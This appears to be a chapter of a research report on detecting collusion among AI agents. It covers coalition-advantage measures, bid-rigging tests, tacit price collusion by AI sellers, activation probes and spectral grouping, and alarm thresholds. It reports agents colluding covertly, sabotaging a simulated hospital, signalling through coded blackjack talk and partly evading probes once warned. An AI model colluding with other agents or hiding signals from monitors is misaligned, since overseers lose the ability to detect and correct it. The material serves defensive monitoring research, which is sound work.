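Both mistakes hurt the team more than the collusion does. The coalition advantage is zero for the collusion, because C had nothing better left to choose, and 7 for the blunder C made alone. It would also be 7 if A and B had tricked C into taking the manual. The watchdog can learn little from either number until it knows how the same agents perform when they have no opportunity to collude.

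### Planned collusion and successful collusion

Nakamura and colleagues made that comparison. In their main experiment, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that the agents collude, and compared the results with runs of the same problems that had no private channel. In another condition, they told the two agents to maximise their own combined reward. They tested 19 models and used a language model to rate the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

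| Models showing an increase, out of 19 | Channel only | Channel and instruction to favour each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

The first column is weak evidence that agents quietly helped each other while their messages looked innocent, because 19 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about 32% of the time. Averaged over all the models, the private channel raised the coalition advantage by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so it may have had no effect on outcomes. There is clearer evidence that the channel changed how the agents talked, since the message rating rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71).

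One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant increase in coalition advantage when the experimenters extended its test from 10 problems to 50. They had chosen this model for the longer test because it already showed a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Comparing messages with actions separates three kinds of collusion:

| | Coalition gains from its actions | Coalition gains nothing |
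|---|---|---|
| **Messages show a plan** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **Messages look innocent** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

A monitor that cannot read the messages can detect only whether the coalition gained. It cannot distinguish direct from hidden collusion, and it misses failed attempts. For example, agents running on Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, planned to collude but gained little. The experimenters then let them choose their tasks first, to check whether other agents had been taking the good ones. Choosing first hardly helped, which suggests that the colluders had overlooked better options.

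Incompetence can resemble sabotage, but it can also hide it. In a simulated hospital, agents representing departments scheduled patients while another agent, the provisioner, distributed supplies. The experimenters told some coalitions to damage the hospital's overall result even at their own expense. Coalitions that included the provisioner raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, where 0 is the best possible result. A coalition of Kimi-K2 departments with the same instructions reached only 0.07, within the range of 0.04 to 0.09 that the experimenters report for honest teams and the less destructive coalitions.

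Careful colluders can also keep regret low. When coalitions with a provisioner were told to benefit themselves without reducing the hospital's total, their regret stayed at the honest level and they usually still did better than the other agents. Regret is therefore better for detecting collusion that reduces the total than collusion that only favours the coalition.

To separate sabotage from incompetence, the watchdog can change the agents' opportunity to collude and see whether the damage changes too. If the agents are merely incompetent, removing their private channel should not reduce the damage. In 40 paired runs with agents told to favour each other, Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private messages and report any coalition to the whole team. The coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. A watchdog that cannot read the messages could instead withhold them at random, as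 in the previous section.

The watchdog's job is easier in these experiments because the task has an exact formula for the team's success and the experimenters know which agents might form the coalition. A watchdog that had to search for a guilty pair among six agents would have 15 pairs to test. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, it would accuse at least one innocent pair more than half the time.

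### Two tests for rigged bids

Competition authorities have a harder version of this problem, because they do not know the firms' costs and so cannot calculate the best possible result. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) worked out what honest bids must look like when the costs are only partly known. Their two main tests apply to auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid wins.

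The first property is conditional independence. Once an analyst accounts for the costs that every firm can observe, such as the distance to the site, whatever is left of one firm's bid should be unrelated to what is left of another's. Suppose four firms bid for road repairs, and past auctions show that a typical bid is $100,000 plus $200 for each mile between the firm and the site. A firm 50 miles away should bid about $110,000. If it bids $116,000, its residual is +6, in thousands of dollars. These are invented residuals from six auctions:

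| Auction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | +6 | −5 | +7 | −6 | +4 | −6 |
| Firm B | −5 | +6 | −6 | +5 | −4 | +4 |
| Firm C | +2 | +3 | −4 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Firm D | −3 | +1 | +2 | −4 | +1 | +3 |

Firms A and B have a correlation of −0.99. Whenever one bids high, the other bids low, as if they were taking turns to win and submitting a token losing bid in between. The other five pairs have correlations between −0.30 and 0.05, which are unremarkable for six auctions. To test a correlation r over n auctions, Bajari and Ye calculate

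z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

If the bids are independent, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For firms A and B, z is about −4.2.

Exchangeability, the other property, means that a firm's bid should depend on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. If firms B and C have the same costs and workload, firm A should bid the same on average whether its nearest competitor is B or C. If it bids $112,000 when B is nearest and $104,000 when C is, it is competing less hard against B than against C. In practice, Bajari and Ye tested whether different firms' bids responded in the same way to distance and to how busy the firms were.

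A study of road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998 tested the bids of 23 pairs of large firms for independence and exchangeability. Four pairs failed the independence test and one failed the exchangeability test, while chance alone should produce about one failure on each. Three of the failing pairs rarely bid against each other, which left two suspicious pairs. Both included the largest firm, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s. In one of these pairs, the residuals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions and a z of −4.7.

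### How shared costs imitate a cartel

Both tests depend on the analyst knowing every cost that the firms know. Suppose firms A and B get quotes from the same subcontractor, while C and D use another. If the quote moves both bids up or down by $4,000, and each firm's private costs vary independently by about $3,000, the residuals of A and B will have a correlation of 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. Over 30 auctions, z would be about 3.9 even if A and B had never communicated, and it would tend to grow with more auctions, strengthening the false evidence of collusion.

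Bajari and Ye had a similar problem in their first analysis, where many pairs of firms failed the tests. Contractors who heard about the pattern suggested that the analysis had left out how familiar each firm was with a state's regulations. When Bajari and Ye added a measure of this, they got the five failures above. The contractors could not explain the two remaining suspicious pairs. A shared cost is also less likely to explain a negative correlation, because it would normally push both bids in the same direction.

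Even so, Bajari and Ye concluded that competition was much more likely than collusion. They calculated the profit margins the bids implied if either of two suspected pairs of firms was colluding, and compared these with the margins that two experienced contractors considered normal. Collusion implied margins above 33% on a tenth of the projects for one pair and above 58% for the other, whereas the contractors thought only 1% of projects earned more than 15%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both contractors were leading bidders in the same market and would have had little reason to admit to large margins.

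Passing the tests does not prove innocence either. If every firm works out its honest bid and adds 10%, the bids will still satisfy both conditions, because the markup raises them without changing their pattern. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had done this. AI instances with the same training might find it easier, since they could all arrive at the same markup without agreeing on it.

For AI instances, a shared prompt or file can play the part of the subcontractor's quote, but the watchdog can usually read it.

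### High prices without messages

In several experiments, AI sellers reached high prices although they could not message each other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of AI agents that set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating.

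In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would have charged 1.92. Over the last 50 rounds, the agents charged 1.79 on average.

The expectation of retaliation helps explain why AI sellers keep prices high. In earlier experiments with GPT-4, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. Each seller can therefore learn that undercutting is unprofitable from the other's prices alone, which anyone can see.

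Small details of the setup can determine how high prices are. Fish and colleagues got lower prices when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary and revised their strategy only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. A watchdog estimating what honest instances would charge must therefore copy the whole setup as well as use the same model.

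The number of sellers matters too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents running on a small DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to settle on high prices with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five sellers, they did not do so within 1,000 rounds. High prices among many sellers are therefore harder to explain by silent adjustment, though the evidence comes from one model in one simulated market.

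Agents can coordinate silently by dividing up markets as well as by raising a single price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that did this with the markets for several products, without being instructed to and without communicating directly.

Reading the agents' reasoning would not necessarily settle whether they are colluding. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model reported that it meant to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices.

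Agents that can talk may reach the same result by agreement. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a business simulation by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A watchdog that saw only the prices could not tell this case from those in which the agents did not communicate.

### From a suspicious pattern to a court case

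Regulators and economists use statistical patterns in outcomes as screens to pick out markets and firms that deserve a closer look. *Detecting Cartels* describes how to look for collusion in prices, sales, market shares and costs. *Missing Bids* reports that very few losing bids in Japanese public auctions were just above the winning one. This is odd under competition, because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more money with little risk of losing. According to the same paper, screens help regulators find cartels and encourage members to confess in return for leniency, but a successful prosecution needs concrete evidence.

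*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that American law draws a similar line. Firms that keep prices high merely by anticipating each other's reactions engage in tacit collusion, which the Supreme Court described in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". Some rulings from the 1930s and 1940s found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but courts now require one. They may infer an agreement from parallel conduct "plus" further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

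Judge Stephen Breyer raised a practical reason for this caution in a 1988 case, when he asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without considering how competitors would react. For algorithms, Hartline and colleagues propose to solve this by requiring sellers to log their data and show that they did not keep passing up easy profits. The researchers also use the word "regret", but they mean the extra money a seller would have made by consistently replacing one price with another.

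Suppose two sellers each have costs of $5 per unit, charge $10 and sell 50 units a day, for a daily profit of $250. If either cut its price to $9 while the other stayed at $10, it would sell all 100 units and make $400. The $150 difference is its daily regret, and a seller whose regret stayed that high for months would fail the audit. It would fail whether it had a secret agreement or feared a price war, so the audit can flag the outcome without finding a communication channel.

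*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a seller can also cheat the audit by misreporting its costs. If the sellers in this example claimed that their costs were $8, each would appear to make $100 a day at either price, and the audit would find no regret. A regulator may be unable to check this claim. A company auditing its own AI instances is better placed to do so, because it often supplied the cost figures itself.

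## Signs in the models' internal activity

A watchdog with access to the models can also examine their internal activity. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, each list has 5,120 numbers. The numbers depend on everything the instance has read so far, including its private instructions, so they may contain information it never writes down.

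A model's internal activity could show that an instance is colluding without showing what it tells its partner. Two instances can invent a new code for every exchange, but each time the sender has to keep track of a secret and the need to hide it. If the model represents that situation in a similar way each time, a monitor can learn to recognise it without decoding the messages.

The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* explains that developers can read the activations of their own models, as can anyone who runs an open model. A watchdog on a marketplace where each company runs its own agent usually cannot read those agents' activations.

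### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) based HELIOS, a framework for detecting collusion within a group, on probes. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which four instances of one model chose between two options. In the colluding version, two of the instances had secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning.

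The researchers took the activations at the last token of each public message from five middle layers of the model. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated colluders from honest members. An instance's score s is the weighted sum of its activations, measured on a common scale. A higher score means the activations look more like a colluder's.

For training, Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 of the 50 colluding discussions in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. The probe therefore learned from unusually clear cases.

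### Combining the scores of a group

Collusion takes at least two instances, and the watchdog rarely knows which ones to suspect. Among n instances there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 11 groups for four instances and 1,013 for ten. For each group, the watchdog can calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the scores are if that group is colluding than if no instances are. It can then judge the whole team by the highest ratio or by the average ratio across all groups.

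These two rules can disagree. Suppose honest instances' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and colluders' scores have mean 2. Each instance in a group then multiplies that group's likelihood ratio by e^(2s − 2). Here are two invented teams of four:

| Scores | Likelihood ratio of the likeliest group | Average over all 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.8, 0.2, −0.5 | 45 | 5.5 |
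| 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 25 | 8.9 |

The top team contains one obvious pair, so it looks worse if the monitor judges each team by its most suspicious group. In the other team no instance stands out, but every possible group is somewhat suspicious, so that team looks worse if the monitor averages over all groups.

As with a known code, the likelihood ratio would be the most powerful test if the watchdog knew which group to suspect and how strong its signal was. Without that knowledge, a single best rule would have to be the most powerful one for every possible group and signal strength. Rose and colleagues know of no such rule and doubt that one exists. In their example of scores collected over time, the highest score works best for catching an instance that rarely colludes but leaves a strong trace, while the average works best for one that always colludes but leaves a faint trace.

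They therefore compared five rules by experiment:

| Rule | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the team |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier based on the scores' mean and three measures of how far apart they are |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier based on all the activations, arranged in order of score |
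| Activation Alignment | How similar the instances' activations are to each other, on average |

Peak Suspicion is a version of the likeliest-group rule for cases where one colluder stands out, and Deception Split is a version for cases where exactly two instances collude. The researchers did not test the average over all groups.

### Blackjack and other tests

The committee discussions are the first part of the NARCBench benchmark. The other two parts test whether the probes work on unfamiliar tasks without retraining. One of these, Transfer, has six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. In the code reviews, one colluder submits code with a security flaw and another writes a thorough-looking review that mentions only cosmetic problems.

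In Stego, a game of blackjack, one colluder counts the cards and signals through table talk whether the remaining deck favours the players, and a partner bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the deck was bad, a casual question about the game meant it was neutral, and an enthusiastic remark meant it was good. A paraphraser that preserved the meaning of the messages would leave such a code intact.

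This table shows the AUROC of the best and worst of the five rules for each model:

| Model | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Transfer, best | Transfer, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

For every model, the best rule worked almost perfectly at blackjack, but anyone monitoring the models would have to choose a rule in advance, and the best rule differed between models. Activation Alignment was the best rule at blackjack for GPT-OSS and the worst for DeepSeek. On the Transfer tasks, it was again the best for GPT-OSS but the worst for three other models.

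Despite high AUROCs, detection was again weaker at a strict threshold. With Llama on the Transfer tasks, the best rule caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-positive rate, and that rate is a rough estimate because there were only 36 honest runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger teams. With eight Qwen instances instead of four, the best AUROC on the Transfer tasks was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the number of colluders, although detection remained easy in blackjack.

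Rose and colleagues also asked language models to judge the blackjack games from the table talk. Each cell shows how many of the 20 colluding games were flagged, then how many of the 20 honest games.

| What the judge received | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A request to look for anything suspicious | 1 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
| A description of card counting | 3 and 0 | 19 and 9 |
| The description and examples of blackjack collusion | 2 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
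| Examples of committee collusion | 1 and 0 | 11 and 0 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the probes were also given only committee examples. Claude caught 11 of the 20 colluding games, while the best probe-based rules separated colluding games from the rest almost completely. But Claude made no mistakes when it had examples of blackjack collusion, even though those examples used other codes. The text therefore contained enough evidence, but Claude needed to know what to look for.

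The blackjack results also show that a high probe score doesn't prove that information passed. If the code worked, the partner's bets should have risen and fallen with the card count, but the correlation averaged only 0.42 across the 20 colluding games and was zero or negative in four. The researchers checked these games and found that the colluders were still trying to use their code but doing it badly. The probes apparently detected the attempt, or the role the instances were playing, whether or not the signal got through.

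### Collusion that nobody requested

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. To test whether the probes work without such instructions, Rose and colleagues used a setting designed by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A software bug cuts their messages short, so neither receives enough to check the other's work properly. An honest reviewer should reject work it cannot check, but some agents accept it.

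At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and later reflections, and judged that they said they were colluding in only two of those 229 rounds, so a monitor that relied on such statements would have missed nearly all of these cases.

The probes transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three rules were close to 0.5. Rose and colleagues point out that some agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded on purpose. If so, some of the labels are wrong, and a collusion probe is unlikely to match them closely.

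How openly agents collude may depend on the model and on which of their texts someone reads. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, applied their own probe to episodes that Shi and colleagues released. The probe did no better than guessing, but a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate the July message board. They ran four agents at a time on GPT-OSS-120B, with a note on a shared board asking for help. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but they mean little with so few positive cases. The probes also came from Qwen3-32B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, so the researchers had to shorten the probes to fit GPT-OSS, whose activations have 2,880. There is no reason to expect numbers in the same position to mean the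 same thing in both models.

### Agents that know about the probe

An instance that knows about the probe might try to change its activations. Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* by warning colluding agents that a probe was watching them. According to Rose and colleagues' summary, the probes still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but caught far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

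These two findings are compatible, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose honest scores average 0, colluders' scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and catches 75% of colluders. If the warning lowers everyone's score by 1, the order doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 0.98, but the same threshold now catches only 37% of colluders.

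Mohsin and Rahman found this pattern too. Their monitor caught 87% of collusion attempts when the agents had not been warned about it, 71% when they had, and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detections. A watchdog should therefore set its threshold using honest instances that have received the same warning. None of these agents had been trained against the probe, and such training could teach them to evade it much more effectively.

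### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

The most serious doubt is that the probes may detect the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. In NARCBench, only the colluders received this instruction. Rose and colleagues kept it out of the final prompt, but it remained in each colluder's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, so it could affect the model's activations throughout. As a check, they trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it could not, as expected. But neither group had received the instruction, so the check could not rule out that the original probes were detecting it.

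Mohsin and Rahman tested the explanation using Qwen3-14B in the NARCBench committee scenarios, adding agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused to follow it. The original kind of probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

Another published detector had the same problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) presents AcMAS, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal, and reports over 97% accuracy on four models. Its code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it from the description. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 19% of agents with no extra instructions.

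A new probe, trained on refusers as well, separated them from colluders with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false positive rate. But the refusers' prompts also contained a sentence saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the private messages and this sentence, and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions with larger models or a code-review task, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe was never trained on messages without their instructions.

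The agents' decisions leave some trace in their internal activity. In another experiment, every agent received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it, so the instruction could not explain the difference between those that joined and those that refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups scored 0.98 on new scenarios and 0.73 in the test with the instruction removed. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts, and it often mistook honest private coordination for collusion.

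There is also some evidence that the model uses what the probe measures. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the activity along the probe's direction while colluders were writing, the colluders' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Removing activity along a random direction did not cause a similar drop.

An operator does not need a probe to detect instructions in a prompt they can read. A probe could help if an instance picked up its instructions from a hacked web page, or if training gave it the same goal without any written instruction.

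To test the second case, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a copy of the model on colluders' replies, leaving out the instruction that had produced them. Given an honest prompt, this copy voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while the original model never did. The probe trained on refusers distinguished this copy from one fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was still 0.991 on public messages written before any colluder had argued openly for the worse option.

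This is the best evidence so far that probes could detect a collusive goal acquired in training, but it has two weaknesses. At its old threshold, the probe flagged every colluding team, but also 21% of teams with the honest fine-tuned copy and 28% of teams with the original model. And because the colluding copy had learned from the replies of instructed colluders, the probe may have detected their style of reply rather than a goal. Instances that developed their own plan might produce different internal activity.

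### Looking for coalitions without a probe

A watchdog with no examples of collusion cannot train a probe, but it can check whether some instances' activations are unusually closely related. Berg and colleagues propose a method for this:

1. Record each agent's activations over many episodes.
2. Estimate the mutual information between the activations of every pair of agents.
3. Divide the agents into two groups, A and B, so that little of this mutual information runs between them.

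For the last step, the method tries to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B)

Here, cut is the total mutual information between the two groups, and vol(A) is the sum of the mutual information that each agent in A shares with every other agent. Without the division, the smallest cut would often split off a single agent that shares little information with the rest.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share 0.5 bits, as do agents 3 and 4, and every other pair shares 0.1. Separating the two close pairs gives a cut of 0.4 and a volume of 1.4 on each side, so the normalized cut is 0.57. Splitting off agent 1 alone gives 1.33. With many agents there are too many divisions to check, so the method approximates the best one by calculating an eigenvector of a matrix built from the mutual information. The eigenvector gives each agent a positive or negative number, and the sign determines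 its group. The method is called spectral because it is based on eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The method always returns two groups, even if there is no coalition. Berg and colleagues therefore divide the average mutual information within the groups by the average between them. A ratio near 1 means that the grouping is arbitrary. In the example, the ratio is 5.

Researchers tested the method on twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, rewarding each network for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. In four of five runs, the method divided up the networks without splitting any group. When two networks swapped groups halfway through training, the method found the new groups in all five runs, even though the rewards soon returned to their previous level.

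The control used twelve separately trained networks. Each learned to imitate one of three fixed rules, so networks with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time without any information passing between them. A method that grouped them by behaviour found three perfect coalitions. When each network received its own random inputs, the spectral method found none, with a ratio of 1.01. But when the networks received the same inputs, a false coalition structure appeared in their activations too.

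The successful control is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The activations of a fixed network depend only on its input, so networks with independent inputs must have independent activations, however they were trained. But in the coordination game, the members of each group received a common target as part of their input. The method may therefore have detected shared input rather than coordination, and instances working on the same task will nearly always share some input.

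Berg and colleagues also tested the method on a language model, again without interacting agents. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, short texts about four people in two teams, and treated the activations at the four names as if they belonged to four agents. The method recovered the teams in all five repetitions, but the ratio was only about 1.09. When the team labels contradicted the description of who worked with whom, the method's grouping matched the labels. The researchers recommend using the method to screen for groups that need a closer look, not to detect collusion or intent on its own.

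A random secret could also help distinguish contact from shared inputs in the models' activations. In the purchasing department, the watchdog could train a probe on the second instance's activations to predict which supplier the coin had selected. If the probe succeeded on purchases it had not trained on, information about the secret must have reached that instance. This might work even if the second instance learned the secret but did not act on it.

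## From a test result to an accusation

A watchdog's tests produce scores, gaps and p-values, but a human who receives one of these along with an accusation needs to know how likely the accused instances are to have colluded. That depends on how many innocent instances the watchdog tested, how it set its threshold, how often it checked the data and what other analyses it tried.

### How many alarms are right

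Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances and its watchdog tests every pair, for a total of 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. Fifty of these pairs collude. The test flags 80% of colluding pairs and 0.1% of innocent ones.

| | Pairs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 50 | 40 |
| Innocent | 499,450 | 499 |

Only 40 of the 539 alarms are right, or about 7%. An alarm is strong evidence of collusion, because it multiplies the odds by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.8/0.001 = 800. But the odds started at about 1 to 10,000, so after the alarm they are still only about 1 to 12.

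People tend to forget the starting odds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often put the figure at 80%. A positive result from the same test is much more likely to be right where guilt is common. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), 16% of a detector's alarms are right when one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% are right when half are.

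A power of 80% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared monitors for misaligned behaviour in general, and the best caught 45% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. With those figures, the company would get about 22 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. False alarms can outnumber true ones even when a detector has a good AUROC. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2% of the runs.

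Nobody knows how many pairs collude in a real company, so the 50 is a guess. The watchdog can raise the share of alarms that are true by testing only pairs known to exchange messages. If each instance exchanges messages with ten others, there are 5,000 pairs to test, and if all 50 colluding pairs are among them, the same test gives 40 true alarms and five false ones. But this would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they communicated through a package repository that OpenAI did not regard as a channel.

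The pattern of alarms can also help identify their cause. False alarms due to chance should be scattered across the company. If 36 alarms fall among the 45 pairs that ten instances can form, chance is not a plausible explanation, though the ten may simply share an unusual prompt. One instance with an odd writing style would instead produce many alarms that all involve that instance.

### Adding a second test

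Suppose the watchdog gives all 539 flagged pairs a second test that is as accurate as the first and independent of it. About 32 of the 40 colluding pairs fail it, along with an average of 0.5 innocent pairs. Now 98% of the remaining accusations are right, but 18 colluding pairs escape instead of ten.

Two tests are independent here if an innocent pair that fails one is no more likely than any other innocent pair to fail the other. Tests on the same logs are seldom independent. For example, two innocent instances that copy phrases from the same template may, for that reason alone, fail both a test of their wording and a test for correlated behaviour. If half of the innocent pairs that failed the first test also fail the second, about 250 false accusations remain alongside the 32 true ones, and only 11% of the accusations are correct.

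Ghanem combines five traces into one score with a single threshold, which avoids counting the same evidence several times. This can keep the false-positive rate correct, but the combined score is still one test.

A second test is most useful when the innocent explanations for the first alarm cannot affect its result. For example, after an alarm about wording, the watchdog could run the random-secret test. A shared template that might explain the wording cannot make one instance's choices depend on coin tosses the watchdog makes afterwards.

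### Setting the threshold on innocent cases

The 0.1% in the example has to come from somewhere, usually from episodes that the watchdog knows to be innocent. The simplest rule is to raise the alarm only when a suspect scores higher than all of them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number n of innocent episodes needed to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most α:

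n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 episodes for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If 0.1% of innocent episodes score above some level, there is only a 5% chance that 2,995 of them will all stay below it. The watchdog would catch more colluders by setting the threshold at the second-highest innocent score instead, but it would then need about 4,700 episodes for the 0.1% rate.

A thousand controls give a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on average, but the true rate for any particular set of a thousand may be higher. There is a 37% chance that it is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. At 0.3%, the company in the example would get about 1,500 false alarms instead of 499.

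The episodes must also be independent. Ten runs of one task may provide little more evidence than a single run. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 independent innocent cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false-positive rate, so the monitor had to abstain. It raised no false alarms there only because it could not raise any alarms.

The false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as one message or one week of a pair's traffic. Gao points out that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per opportunity will flag 40% of innocent tasks that have ten independent opportunities. At 0.1% per message, a pair that exchanges 200 innocent messages has an 18% chance of at least one alarm.

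None of this helps if the suspects do different work from the controls. Gao monitored the internal activity of agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark where some of the data an agent reads contains planted instructions. Thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Gao calculated that if the old and new tasks were alike, a rate as high as 18.7% would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. False alarms can also concentrate in one kind of work. At the 5% threshold, one monitor flagged 2.7% of innocent cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

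Harder cases also cause more false alarms. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent runs, but 38.7% of innocent runs chosen to be difficult. Suspect runs may well resemble the difficult ones, since something about them drew attention. A watchdog should therefore take its controls from the same kind of work as the suspect runs, and should not report a false-positive rate if it has too few controls.

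The watchdog's scores can also rise because its developer has updated the model, even if the suspects behave exactly as before. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a check for AI judges that would also suit a watchdog. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of cases that humans have labelled. Since those cases never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, the check correctly identified an unannounced change of judge in all 60 runs.

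### Evidence that builds up over time

A p-value is valid for a single look at the data. If the watchdog recalculates it as the data accumulate and stops at the first low value, it gives an innocent pair many chances to look guilty. A test at the 5% level, repeated at ten evenly spaced points, raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. Rose and colleagues note that with no limit on the number of looks, the result will eventually cross any fixed p-value threshold by chance.

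Li measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms, using scores from an AI judge that had not changed. A common statistical test, rerun at the 5% level after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the score sequences. Li's method instead uses e-values, which anyone can check after every observation without causing extra false alarms.

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) explains it as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. The watchdog starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds that the suspects are colluding. If they are innocent, the watchdog cannot expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence against innocence.

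In the random-secret test, for example, the watchdog could bet 20% of its money before each purchase that the second instance will choose the supplier the coin picked. A match multiplies its money by 1.2 and a mismatch by 0.8. If no information passes between the instances, both are equally likely, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. With 124 matches in 200 purchases, the watchdog ends with 1.2¹²⁴ × 0.8⁷⁶, or about 284 times its original money.

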